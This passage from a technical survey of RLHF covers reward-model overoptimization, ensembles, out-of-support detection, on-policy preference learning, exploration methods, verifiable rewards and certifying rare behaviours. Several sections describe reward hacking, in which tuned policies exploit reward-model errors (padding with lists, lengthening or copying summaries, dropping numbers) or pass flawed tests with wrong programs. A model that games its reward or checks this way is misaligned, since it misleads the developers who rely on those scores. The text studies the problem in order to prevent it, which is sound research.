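Suppose two responses each have probability 0.01 under the base model. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, but the reward model scores both 0.5. All other responses have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.07. But the learned reward is the same whichever of the two responses is better, so whatever the algorithm does, its average true reward will be at most 0.5 in one of those two cases. A policy that always gives the better response gets 1, and its coverage coefficient is just 100.

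Drawing more candidates can also make best-of-N worse. The bound on its shortfall contains one term that shrinks as $N$ grows, because a good response is more likely to be among the candidates, and another that grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, because the candidates include more responses that the reward model badly overrates. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the second term is 0.2 at 16 draws and 1 at 400, ignoring constants. A tighter proof could not remove this growth in general, since for any large enough $N$ there are problems where the shortfall reaches that order, up to logarithmic factors. In an experiment on grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased, but a version of best-of-N with a chi-squared penalty avoided the fall.

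Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether this is the right way to measure either the error or the loss. (Block worked on both papers.) Because comparisons show only which response people prefer, Sriraman and Block judge a reward model by how often it disagrees with the true ordering of two typical responses, and they judge a policy by how often it beats the base model. By those measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal. They also note that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the penalized version or needed fewer samples.

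Sriraman and Block don't dispute that too large an $N$ leads to overoptimization, and they propose their own variant to prevent it. The disagreement matters more for the claims a developer wants to make. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one equally, as one loss each. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ordering error doesn't guarantee a small shortfall in average reward, so their result supports claims about which policy wins more often but can't bound the harm in the cases where that policy loses.

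### Ensembles and their shared errors

Since the scores of different reward models diverge where labels are scarce, their disagreement might serve as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in the order of the data and the starting values of the last layer. They tried three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_5$ for a response, namely the average $\bar r$, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

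$$\min_i r_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar r - \lambda \cdot \tfrac15\sum_{i=1}^5 (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard and supplied the training labels. In half the experiments, 25 percent of those labels were flipped to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-N sampling, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30 percent over a single reward model when the labels were clean and by up to about 75 percent when they were noisy. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its members eliminated overoptimization for up to 12,500 sampled responses, but averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy.

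In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to avoid overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced quality. Ensembles therefore look like a nearly complete solution, though these experiments again used a reward model as the judge.

Eisenstein and colleagues found a smaller benefit from ensembles with human-labeled data. In best-of-N selection of Reddit summaries, their largest single reward models gave an average win rate of 85.3 percent against the untuned policy. An ensemble of five with the same pretraining gave 87.3 percent, and one of five with different pretraining gave 90 percent. On the faithfulness task, ensembles hardly helped.

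The earlier numerical example suggests why. If five reward models have independent errors, averaging their scores divides the error variance by five, and the true quality of the highest-scoring of 16 responses rises from 1.25 to 1.61. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, it rises only to 1.40. If all five overrate responses with the same flaw by the same amount, neither averaging their scores nor taking the lowest reduces that error.

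Eisenstein and colleagues found several flaws shared by the reward models in an ensemble. About 8 percent of the assistant responses in the preference data contained lists, with little difference between preferred and rejected ones. After tuning against the ensemble, roughly half of responses contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Summaries tuned for faithfulness instead became short and left out numbers, which made false statements easy to avoid. The reward models all gave higher scores for these changes, so the ensemble had no disagreement to penalize.

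Ensembles of reward models seem to measure uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models may therefore agree on a strange response only because they started from similar pretraining and learned from the same labels.

The same problem affects evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the tuned policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization than the reward model's, so a second reward model trained on the same data is a weak check on the first.

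### Detecting unfamiliar text directly

Instead of asking whether reward models disagree, one can ask whether the response resembles the text they learned from. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, do this one token at a time. They keep the reward model's original language-modeling layer alongside the new one that outputs a score, and train it to predict the next token in the preference data. This gives an estimate of $\mu(a \mid s)$, the probability of token $a$ after the text so far, $s$. A response counts as supported if all of its tokens have positive probability. (In practice, one has to treat very small probabilities as zero.)

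They then collected responses produced during tuning and compared each with one from the initial model. The reward model agreed with a simulated judge on 75.91 percent of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on its ordinary test set, but on only 58.10 percent of the pairs with unsupported responses. Unfamiliarity may not explain all of this difference, because unsupported responses became more common as tuning went on, and tuning favors responses that the reward model overrates. Still, the test separates trustworthy scores from untrustworthy ones fairly well without new labels.

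Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, uses this test in reinforcement learning. The algorithm estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of writing each token, including the reward expected later, and updates it by the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \mu(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding the token, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. Unsupported tokens thus always look like the worst choice. A KL penalty charges for every departure from the base model, but this rule leaves the policy free to move anywhere within the supported text.

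Dai and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. A larger reward model built on Llama 3 8B provided the gold reward used for evaluation. The method reached the highest gold reward at all three sizes, beating ordinary reinforcement learning, KL penalties, a cap on the learned reward and two kinds of ensemble. Its gold reward kept rising at KL distances where the gold reward of the penalized policies had already begun to fall.

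This is close to enforcing positivity, so it rules out all new behavior outside the supported text, good or bad. A supported response may still be poorly covered. If the cutoff is below 1 percent, a response in which every token had a 1 percent chance would pass, although it would look nothing like typical labeled text. The method also doesn't correct for wrong cues that are common in the data. Dai and colleagues add that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported responses at all, and that human preferences vary more than those of the judge they used.

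### Asking labelers for reasons

More information per label might have helped the feeding robot's reward model choose between distance and signed difference. A test for unfamiliar text wouldn't have, since both fit the labels. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) attach a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's feature space. Training then splits each robot trajectory's features into a part along that direction and a remainder. The first part has to explain the preference, and the remainder should contribute equally to both trajectories' scores.

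One experiment simulated a robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red and the smaller one blue, so color predicted the label as well as size did. The colors were swapped at test time.

A reward model trained on picking alone ordered 98 percent of pairs correctly before the swap and 54 percent after it. Adding a second task, placing a cube, in which the larger cube was always blue, raised accuracy after the swap only to 60 percent. A model trained on both tasks can still learn to look for red when picking and blue when placing. Adding reasons to the two tasks raised accuracy after the swap to 82 percent. This gain depended largely on how the model used the reasons, since a simpler method with the same reasons reached only 62 percent.

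Labelers wouldn't have to explain every choice, since accuracy was still 78 percent with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons. In a different set of tasks, the method also improved accuracy from 55 to 66 percent on a task with no preference labels. But with four cube tasks, accuracy on pulling after the swap was lower with reasons (86 percent) than without them (91 percent).

Reasons help because they supply the missing assumption about which feature matters. How much they help depends on how well the person explains the choice. Here a program generated both the preferences and the reasons, so the reasons were always relevant. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy or expensive. A labeler also can't name a hazard that none of the labeled responses contain.

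### Where reward models held up

Reward models don't always fail on responses unlike their training data. The transfer between languages described earlier is one example, and some of the experiments above also showed little or no decline. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that Rafailov and colleagues trained with IPO showed almost no overoptimization in the range of KL tested, while the 1-billion-parameter models declined almost immediately.

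Kwa and colleagues looked for extreme scores on a language model's ordinary responses and on sequences of 1,024 random tokens, which are about as unlike labeled text as possible. On the random tokens, the smaller reward model's scores still looked roughly normally distributed. The larger model's scores were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Scores without extreme values can still be wrong, but they make the worst kind of exploitation less likely.

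The most puzzling success came from a reward model trained only on pushing a cube, without any reasons. Color predicted its training labels perfectly, yet it still ordered 98.7 percent of pairs correctly after the colors were swapped. Color was also a perfect predictor for picking up a cube, and nothing in the labels distinguished the two tasks, but accuracy on picking fell to 54 percent. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the test with camera images instead of the simulator's description of the scene, accuracy on pushing dropped to 61 percent.

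## Getting rare behavior labeled: new samples, new labels and designed datasets

Hwang and colleagues found out where their reward models failed only by testing them on new examples. The developer of a language model can also collect new evidence, by generating new responses and having people judge them. If the old reward model scores the responses instead, they add no human evidence, however many there are.

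### New responses, old judgments

Standard RLHF generates new responses throughout training, while DPO reuses recorded ones. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023), an early analysis of this difference, divides a tuned policy's shortfall into error in the reward model, error from training on only a few responses per prompt, and error from training on a limited set of prompts. Sampling fresh responses removes the error from having few responses, and adding unlabeled prompts reduces the error from having few prompts, but neither changes the error in the reward model.

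In the simulations, methods that used fresh responses and extra prompts did best. But the simulated labels covered responses chosen uniformly at random, so no response was rare. The experiments tested how well a policy can exploit a reward model, not whether the reward model is right about unfamiliar behavior.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger argument that training on responses sampled from the policy can't add any information about what people prefer. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data can't add information about its source. The reward model is a processed version of the human votes, and the sampled responses contain no votes.

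They also prove that, under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO have the same solutions. Suppose the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, so that every possible reward model equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, up to a constant for each prompt. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons is then the same problem as DPO written in different variables. Putting the fitted reward into the formula for the ideal tuned policy gives

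$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\hat r/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \frac{\hat\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \;=\; \hat\pi_{\text{DPO}},$$

so reinforcement learning takes a longer route to the policy that DPO finds directly. This holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, provided that both methods optimize perfectly and the policy class contains the solution.

The theorem is consistent with Song and colleagues' result that RLHF needs less coverage than DPO. RLHF had that advantage because its learned reward was bounded and DPO's implied reward was not, so the two methods no longer optimized over the same set of functions. The theorem also describes the whole set of solutions, not which one a given training run will reach. When the labels don't cover a response, many solutions fit equally well but treat that response differently.

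### Why fresh samples help anyway

Online training usually beats offline training, even with no new labels. Swamy and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries. They used the DPO loss in every run so that only the training data differed. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original human comparisons, and used the top and bottom summaries as a new pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

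| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of offline DPO raised the smaller model only to 52.2 percent, so extra training doesn't explain the difference.

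Swamy and colleagues considered several other explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Poor control of the KL divergence probably contributes, but the gap remained even though these runs all used the same form of regularization. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the explanation that redundant samples make optimization easier. An online round still improved the offline DPO model when all the labeled pairs came from a single policy, so the online advantage didn't depend on the reward model learning from more varied responses.

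Separate reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than the rewards implied by DPO, and were better at picking the best of many new samples. Swamy and colleagues point out that this advantage still needs explaining, because both started from the same network and learned from the same preference data.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a reward model can learn a fairly simple judge from the votes, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well with it. DPO has to use the same votes to learn the harder task of writing summaries.

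If this is right, the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the summaries were two words long, and online training raised the win rate from 21.9 to 23.2 percent. In another, the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, which a judge could compute only by knowing that summary. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352. Both results fit this prediction, but they come from one small model, and other differences between the tasks might matter.

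If this explanation is right, online training makes better use of old votes by assuming that the true reward is simple. This assumption is often good but can fail for rare behavior. In the earlier hazard example, a method that favors simple rewards would choose one that ignores the hazard, because that is the simplest reward that fits the votes.

### How new labels improve later ones

New human judgments on the policy's own responses add evidence and change which responses the next round will cover. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, work out how much this can save.

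They begin with a limit on offline learning. Let $C$ be a coverage coefficient for the target policy, the ideal KL-penalized policy under the true reward. It compares how much features vary under the target with how much they vary under the base model. In their worst case there is one prompt, a target that gives all responses about equally often, and a base model that almost never gives some of them. Kim and colleagues prove that any method using $n$ comparisons from the base model then needs

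$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

to bring the policy's parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the target's. As in the earlier problem with two options, only about one comparison in $C$ is informative, so each gain in precision costs $C$ times as much as it would with good coverage.

On-policy DPO avoids paying this price repeatedly. In each round, the developer samples pairs from the current policy, has them labeled, and runs DPO on the new batch, still with the base model as the reference. With bounded rewards, the total number of comparisons is, up to logarithmic factors, the larger of

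$$C \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $R$ limits how far the target's parameters can be from the base model's. High precision still costs $1/\varepsilon^2$, as in any statistical problem, but coverage no longer multiplies it.

The proof follows the distance $\rho_k$ between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds. Let $C(\rho)$ be the worst coverage that any policy within distance $\rho$ of the target can have. A batch of $n$ comparisons from the current policy then gives

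$$\rho_{k+1}^2 \;\approx\; \frac{A\; C(\rho_k)}{n},$$

where $A$ collects the other factors, such as the number of features. A policy closer to the target has better coverage of it, which makes the next batch more informative, which brings the policy closer still.

For example, suppose $C(\rho) = e^{2\rho}$, the base model is at distance 5, each batch has 22,000 comparisons, and $A = 1$.

| Batch | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
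|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.007 |

The three batches use 66,000 comparisons. Offline learning at a rate of $C/\varepsilon^2$ would need about 470 million to get as close. In the theorem, $A$ is at least in the thousands, so the pattern is realistic but these numbers are not.

However, the first batch has to be large enough. With batches of 500, the bound after the first round would be 6.6, which is worse than the starting distance, so the argument would fail at the first step. Kim and colleagues also show that if coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, the best schedule uses a large first batch, smaller ones in the middle and a large final batch for precision.

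The theorem has demanding assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward must be linear in known features, and the target policy must vary in every feature direction. Coverage also has to change fairly smoothly with distance. The labels must come from the preferences one wants to learn, because the policy otherwise converges to whatever the labeler prefers. (People may also be less reliable at judging unfamiliar outputs.)

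Kim and colleagues' experiments show the predicted improvement, but reward models supplied the labels. They tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat prompts and measured its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three passes of offline DPO raised the win rate from 32.0 to 41.3 percent, while three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4 percent. On Reddit summaries, offline DPO began to get worse after the first pass, while on-policy DPO kept its lead over five rounds.

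These experiments fairly test how quickly a policy learns its labeler's preferences. But the labeler was a fixed reward model, so the later rounds added no human judgments, and the results can't show that people would prefer the new responses. Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 are closer to what the theorem describes, because people judged the latest models' responses.

### Waiting for the first useful label

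Sampling from the current policy doesn't help much until the rare response appears. In the first round, the current policy is the base model, so a one-in-a-million response is as hard to find as it was offline.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this wait can be extremely long. They construct a problem with just two responses, where the base model rarely gives the better one. In each round, the developer samples a pair from the current policy, gets a label, and runs DPO on all the labels so far. For up to

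$$T = \tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, there is a constant chance that every policy along the way stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable penalized reward. At $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. The policy never tries the better response, so it never gets a label that would make it try again.

Their method, XPO, explores deliberately. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the base model. It then adds a term to the usual DPO loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$:

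$$\min_\pi\; \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

The first term lowers the probability of what the base model usually writes, which makes other responses more likely. The DPO term steers probability away from responses that labelers have already rejected, so much of it goes to responses nobody has tried. Some of these may be improvements, and the bad ones will become less likely once labelers reject them and the policy is trained on those labels.

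DPO also moves probability to unlabeled responses. This was a flaw in the offline setting, but it is useful here because someone judges the new responses before the next update.

XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, the coverage that the best possible data distribution would provide, regardless of the base model. If there are only two possible responses, sampling each half the time keeps every density ratio at or below 2, even if the base model produces one of them once in a billion attempts. The number of labels needed grows roughly as coverability divided by $\varepsilon^2$. But for unrestricted text, coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is useful only if the policy class is highly structured. XPO's new loss may also be hard to minimize. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with considerably fewer labels.

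Exploration can reduce the number of labels more than the amount of computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and generated samples separately. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, they prove that in the worst case any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling the model must draw on the order of

$$\min\left\{\, C_{\max}(\pi^*_\beta),\;\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta} \,\right\}$$

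samples, where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the ideal tuned policy and $C_{\max}$ its largest density ratio relative to the base model. With the numbers from the running example, this is about 766,000. At 500 tokens each, that comes to almost 400 million tokens. A developer might well spend this much on one important problem, but not on every prompt.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids this growth in labels. It uses extra computation to sample from the base model and find informative responses, and only those need labels. The number of labels depends on the number of features and the desired accuracy, but not on the base model's coverage. XPO changes only the training objective and explores with the policies it trains. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can, in general, be efficient in both labels and computation.

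### Choosing what people compare

The bound on samples assumes that the model produces the responses. A developer can also choose the comparisons that would be most informative and produce the responses for them some other way.

Statisticians call this optimal design. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that any set of items whose features span $d$ dimensions can be sampled so that the worst prediction variance over all the items is proportional to $d$, which means that no item is poorly covered, even if it would rarely occur naturally.

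Suppose the base model cites a source in one answer in a million. About two in a million pairs of its answers then differ in whether they cite a source. If the developer instead builds a dataset that includes a citation in each answer with probability one half, half the pairs differ. One comparison from the designed dataset is then worth about 250,000 ordinary ones for learning the value of a citation.

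Kim and colleagues adapt this idea to preferences, where only differences between responses to the same prompt matter. Their preferential G-optimal design first finds the most informative mix of responses for each prompt, then the most informative mix of prompts. Half the comparisons in each batch come from this design and half from the current policy. The designed half makes the first update accurate enough that the new policy covers the target well, and the second round then reaches the desired accuracy. The method uses on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in total, up to logarithmic factors, with no coverage coefficient for the base model.

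The developer can choose the designed comparisons before training starts, but the second round uses samples from the updated policy, so the full method is not offline. Still, a fixed dataset can be enough to estimate reward gaps fairly precisely if the reward is linear in the known features. For a single prompt with 20 features and 10,000 comparisons from the best design, the earlier formula gives a standard error of at most 0.13 for any reward gap near an even split.

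The offline lower bound is also consistent with this. It applies to comparisons sampled from the base model, and Kim and colleagues note that if the responses came from another source, that source's coverage would replace the base model's. So the main obstacle is relying on the base model for samples, more than fixing the dataset in advance.

The design can vary only the features on its list, so it may never produce a pair that differs in a hazard missing from the list. As described, the method also has to search all possible responses to every prompt, which is impossible for text.

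Human writers can approximate such a design without searching. The simplest way is to change one property of ordinary responses and ask people to compare the two versions. Suppose a developer adds a warning about drug interactions to 1,000 medical answers and labelers prefer the new version 600 times. The estimated preference is 60 percent with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, even if the base model almost never writes such warnings. This is an average over those 1,000 answers, so the warning may be unwelcome in other contexts.

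Editing a model's response has the advantage of leaving most of it unchanged. Responses that people write from scratch may also differ from the model's in length, tone and typing errors, and the reward model may learn to favor text that looks human. Having people write both the better and the worse response avoids some of this. Written bad examples are also useful because labels on good new behavior don't show how bad similar but hazardous behavior is.

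Meta ranked every edited Llama 3 response above both originals by rule, so that ranking reflects one person's belief that the edit was an improvement. A blind comparison by someone else would be stronger evidence of improvement.

Where unlabeled behavior already exists, developers can choose which pairs people should judge. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for recorded attempts at simulated control tasks. It trains several reward models, uses each to estimate the value of the recorded situations, and asks people to compare the two attempts whose difference in value the estimates disagree about most. This focuses the questions on what matters for choosing a good policy, and it produced strong results on some robot tasks with only ten comparisons. But the method can't ask about behavior nobody recorded, and disagreement won't reveal an error that all the models share.

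### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Researchers also dispute whether training with new feedback can produce abilities the base model lacked or only makes its rare successes more common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. It found that the tuned models' reasoning was already within the base models' sampling distribution. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training, and six popular algorithms performed similarly. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, added new ways of reasoning.

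Training can raise a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems once in 1,000 attempts, and training raises one success rate to 90 percent and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 0.1 to 45 percent. But with 10,000 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the tuned model would solve only one.

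*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems. This could plausibly work because easier problems can make each step of a hard solution more likely. If a solution needs three steps that the base model takes 1 percent of the time each, the base model finds the whole solution once in a million attempts. If easier problems first raise each step to 50 percent, one attempt in eight succeeds, and training on the hard problem gets plenty of feedback. The negative results from 2025 also concern the methods and models of that time, so they don't establish a limit on later training.

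Whether training creates a new ability or strengthens an old one matters less for justification. A response can be within the base model's distribution and still appear only once in a million attempts. If training makes it common, the original preference labels cover it equally poorly in both cases.

### Answers a program can check

The training in this dispute relies on a kind of feedback that avoids much of the coverage problem. Foster and colleagues give the example of a formal proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. If the goal is a valid proof of a given statement, one can write

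$$r^*(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker accepts } y \text{ as a proof of } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and compute the true reward of any response directly. The base model's probability of writing the proof doesn't appear in this definition. A proof that it would write once in a trillion attempts is as valid as one it writes every time.

Old preference labels can't do this, because we would have to infer a new response's reward from labels on other responses. Those labels are also noisy, whereas the checker needs to run only once, on the new response.

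The lower bound on the samples needed to find a rare answer still applies with a checker, but running a program on 766,000 attempts is far cheaper than having people read them. The developer can also keep the checker in place after training and return only answers that pass. Passing the check then justifies each returned answer, even if the policy that wrote it is unreliable.

The justification covers only what the checker tests. A valid proof may prove the wrong thing if someone mistranslated the original question into formal language. A program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs, delete a user's files or be impossible to maintain. Few of the qualities people compare in ordinary answers, such as tact or clarity, have such a checker.

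Imperfect checkers are especially risky when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in a million attempts, and the test suite wrongly accepts one incorrect program in 10,000. In a million attempts, about 100 incorrect programs pass along with the correct one, so about 99 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. Reinforcement learning would then mostly reinforce incorrect programs that pass the tests. A checker can justify a rare behavior only if its false acceptances are much rarer than the behavior.

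## Certifying a behavior the data does not cover

A proof checker can show whether a single answer is valid. But a developer about to release a tuned model needs to know about answers the model hasn't written yet, and few of those will have a checker. A certificate would cover all of them at once, but offline comparisons alone can seldom justify issuing one.

### What a certificate contains

Take the statement "On prompts from hospital staff, the released model recommends an unsafe drug dose in fewer than one answer in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence." It names a behavior (recommending doses), a distribution of prompts $D$, a harm $h(x,y)$ that is 1 for an unsafe dose and 0 otherwise, a bound and a confidence level. If $\hat\varepsilon$ is the bound computed from the evidence, the general form is

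$$P\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[h(x,y)\big] \le \hat\varepsilon\Big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

The outer probability describes the method. With $\delta = 0.05$, the method gives a bound that is too low at most one time in 20.

The statement about doses still needs to list its assumptions, because without them a reader can't tell when the certificate has stopped applying. If pharmacists judged a sample of answers, the statement depends on the sampled prompts resembling future ones and on the pharmacists recognizing an unsafe dose. It also depends on hospitals using the model the pharmacists tested, with the same sampling settings and standing instructions.

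A high reward score has almost none of these parts. It predicts which of two responses people would prefer, without an error bound, and either response might contain an unsafe dose.

A regret bound, which limits how far a policy can fall short of one the data covers, comes closer. It does have a bound, a confidence level and assumptions, but it concerns average reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a theorem guarantees that the tuned policy is at most 0.01 worse than a covered policy $\pi^*$. The tuned policy could match $\pi^*$ on 99 percent of its answers and give the worst possible answer on the rest. Reducing the bound to 0.0001 would take about 10,000 times as many comparisons at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Even a regret of zero allows some terrible answers if small improvements elsewhere make up for them. (A quantilizer's cap on harm can support a certificate, but only once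 someone has measured the base model's harm rate.)

### Assuming the worst about uncovered responses

The most cautious way to evaluate a policy is to assume nothing about uncovered responses except the range of their rewards. The economist Charles Manski worked out this approach for problems such as surveys in which some people don't answer, and Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general result. Let $u$ be the share of the tuned policy's probability that falls on off-support responses. Its value is then a weighted average of two parts:

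$$J(\pi) = (1-u)\,J_{\text{covered}} + u\,J_{\text{uncovered}}$$

Enough labels will determine the first part. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second can be anything from 0 to $u$, so

$$(1-u)\,J_{\text{covered}} \;\le\; J(\pi) \;\le\; (1-u)\,J_{\text{covered}} + u.$$

If 30 percent of the policy's probability is off support and the covered part averages 0.8, the policy's value lies between $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ and $0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86$. More labels from the same source would make the 0.8 more precise, but the interval would stay 0.3 wide. This is the partial identification mentioned earlier.

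The range is sometimes enough to show whether tuning helped. If the base model averages 0.5, the tuned policy is better whatever its uncovered responses are like, but if the base model averages 0.6, these data can't settle the question. A developer who knows how the labeled responses were sampled can estimate $u$ without new labels by drawing responses from the tuned policy and checking how many the labeling process could never have produced.

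Comparisons don't determine absolute rewards, so with preference data we need a quantity whose range is known, such as the win rate against the base model. In the running example, ordinary responses contribute 0.117 to the tuned policy's win rate. If we treat the rare response as not covered by the data, it contributes between 0 and 0.766, so the win rate lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The earlier importance-weighted estimate of 0.12 was the bottom of this interval, and the true value was 0.74.

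Getting a single number from such data requires an assumption about the missing part. For example, assuming that uncovered responses are as good on average as covered ones gives a value of exactly 0.8. Manski points out that no data can refute such an assumption, because it concerns only outcomes that nobody observed. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. However, there are many options between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single number.

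### Assuming that reward changes gradually

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, explore part of that room. They assume that an action's average outcome can't change abruptly between similar cases. The same idea works for responses if we have a distance $d$ between prompt-response pairs. Writing $z$ for such a pair, the assumption is that for some constant $L$,

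$$|r^*(z) - r^*(z')| \;\le\; L\,d(z,z').$$

This is called Lipschitz smoothness. Every covered pair $z'$ then limits the reward of an uncovered pair $z$, and the tightest of these limits are

$$\max_{z'}\big[r^*(z') - L\,d(z,z')\big] \;\le\; r^*(z) \;\le\; \min_{z'}\big[r^*(z') + L\,d(z,z')\big].$$

The earlier policy puts 30 percent of its probability on responses the data does not cover. Suppose each of these responses is at a distance of 0.1 from a covered one with reward 0.8, and no other covered response gives a tighter limit.

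| $L$ | Reward of uncovered responses | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.785 to 0.815 |
| 1 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| 8 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.86 |

With $L = 2$, the policy beats a base model that averages 0.6. With $L = 8$, the assumption adds nothing.

Khan and colleagues also prove that unlabeled responses never tighten the limits on each other. By the triangle inequality, going from a labeled response to a new one through an unlabeled one is never shorter than going directly. A developer therefore can't extend a guarantee by generating a chain of small, harmless-looking changes unless someone labels the intermediate steps.

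The result depends on $L$, and the data can rule out values that are too small. Khan and colleagues tested this on simulated logs built from a yeast classification dataset with eight features. With $L = 2$, the fitted outcomes satisfied the assumption in every simulated log of 4,000 observations but in only 10.6 percent of those with 10,000. So thousands of observations can fail to reveal that an assumption is wrong. The data never ruled out values of 3 or more, and at the largest sample size the resulting intervals contained the policy's true value, to within 0.01, about 97 to 98 percent of the time. But $L = 5$ is very loose, because the outcome in one case then places no limit on the outcome in another that differs by 0.2 in a single feature.

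More importantly, this check only works where there are labels. A reward that changes gently across all the covered responses and then drops sharply just beyond them would pass the check with any amount of data. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" differ by one character, and if the labels include only small doses, they don't show where the danger begins. A distance based on dose would handle this better than one based on spelling, and Khan and colleagues say that domain knowledge should guide the choice of features and distance. That advice is reasonable for drug doses but much harder to follow for a behavior nobody has seen, because the distance may leave out the feature that makes the behavior dangerous, as in the earlier hazard example.

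The method also needs a lot of data when there are many features. With $d$ features, the error in the estimated limits shrinks only as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and Khan and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. With eight features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. The standard ways of computing confidence intervals probably don't apply here either, and Khan and colleagues leave that problem to future work. The estimated limits therefore don't yet come with the stated confidence level that a certificate requires.

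### A good average with an unbounded harm

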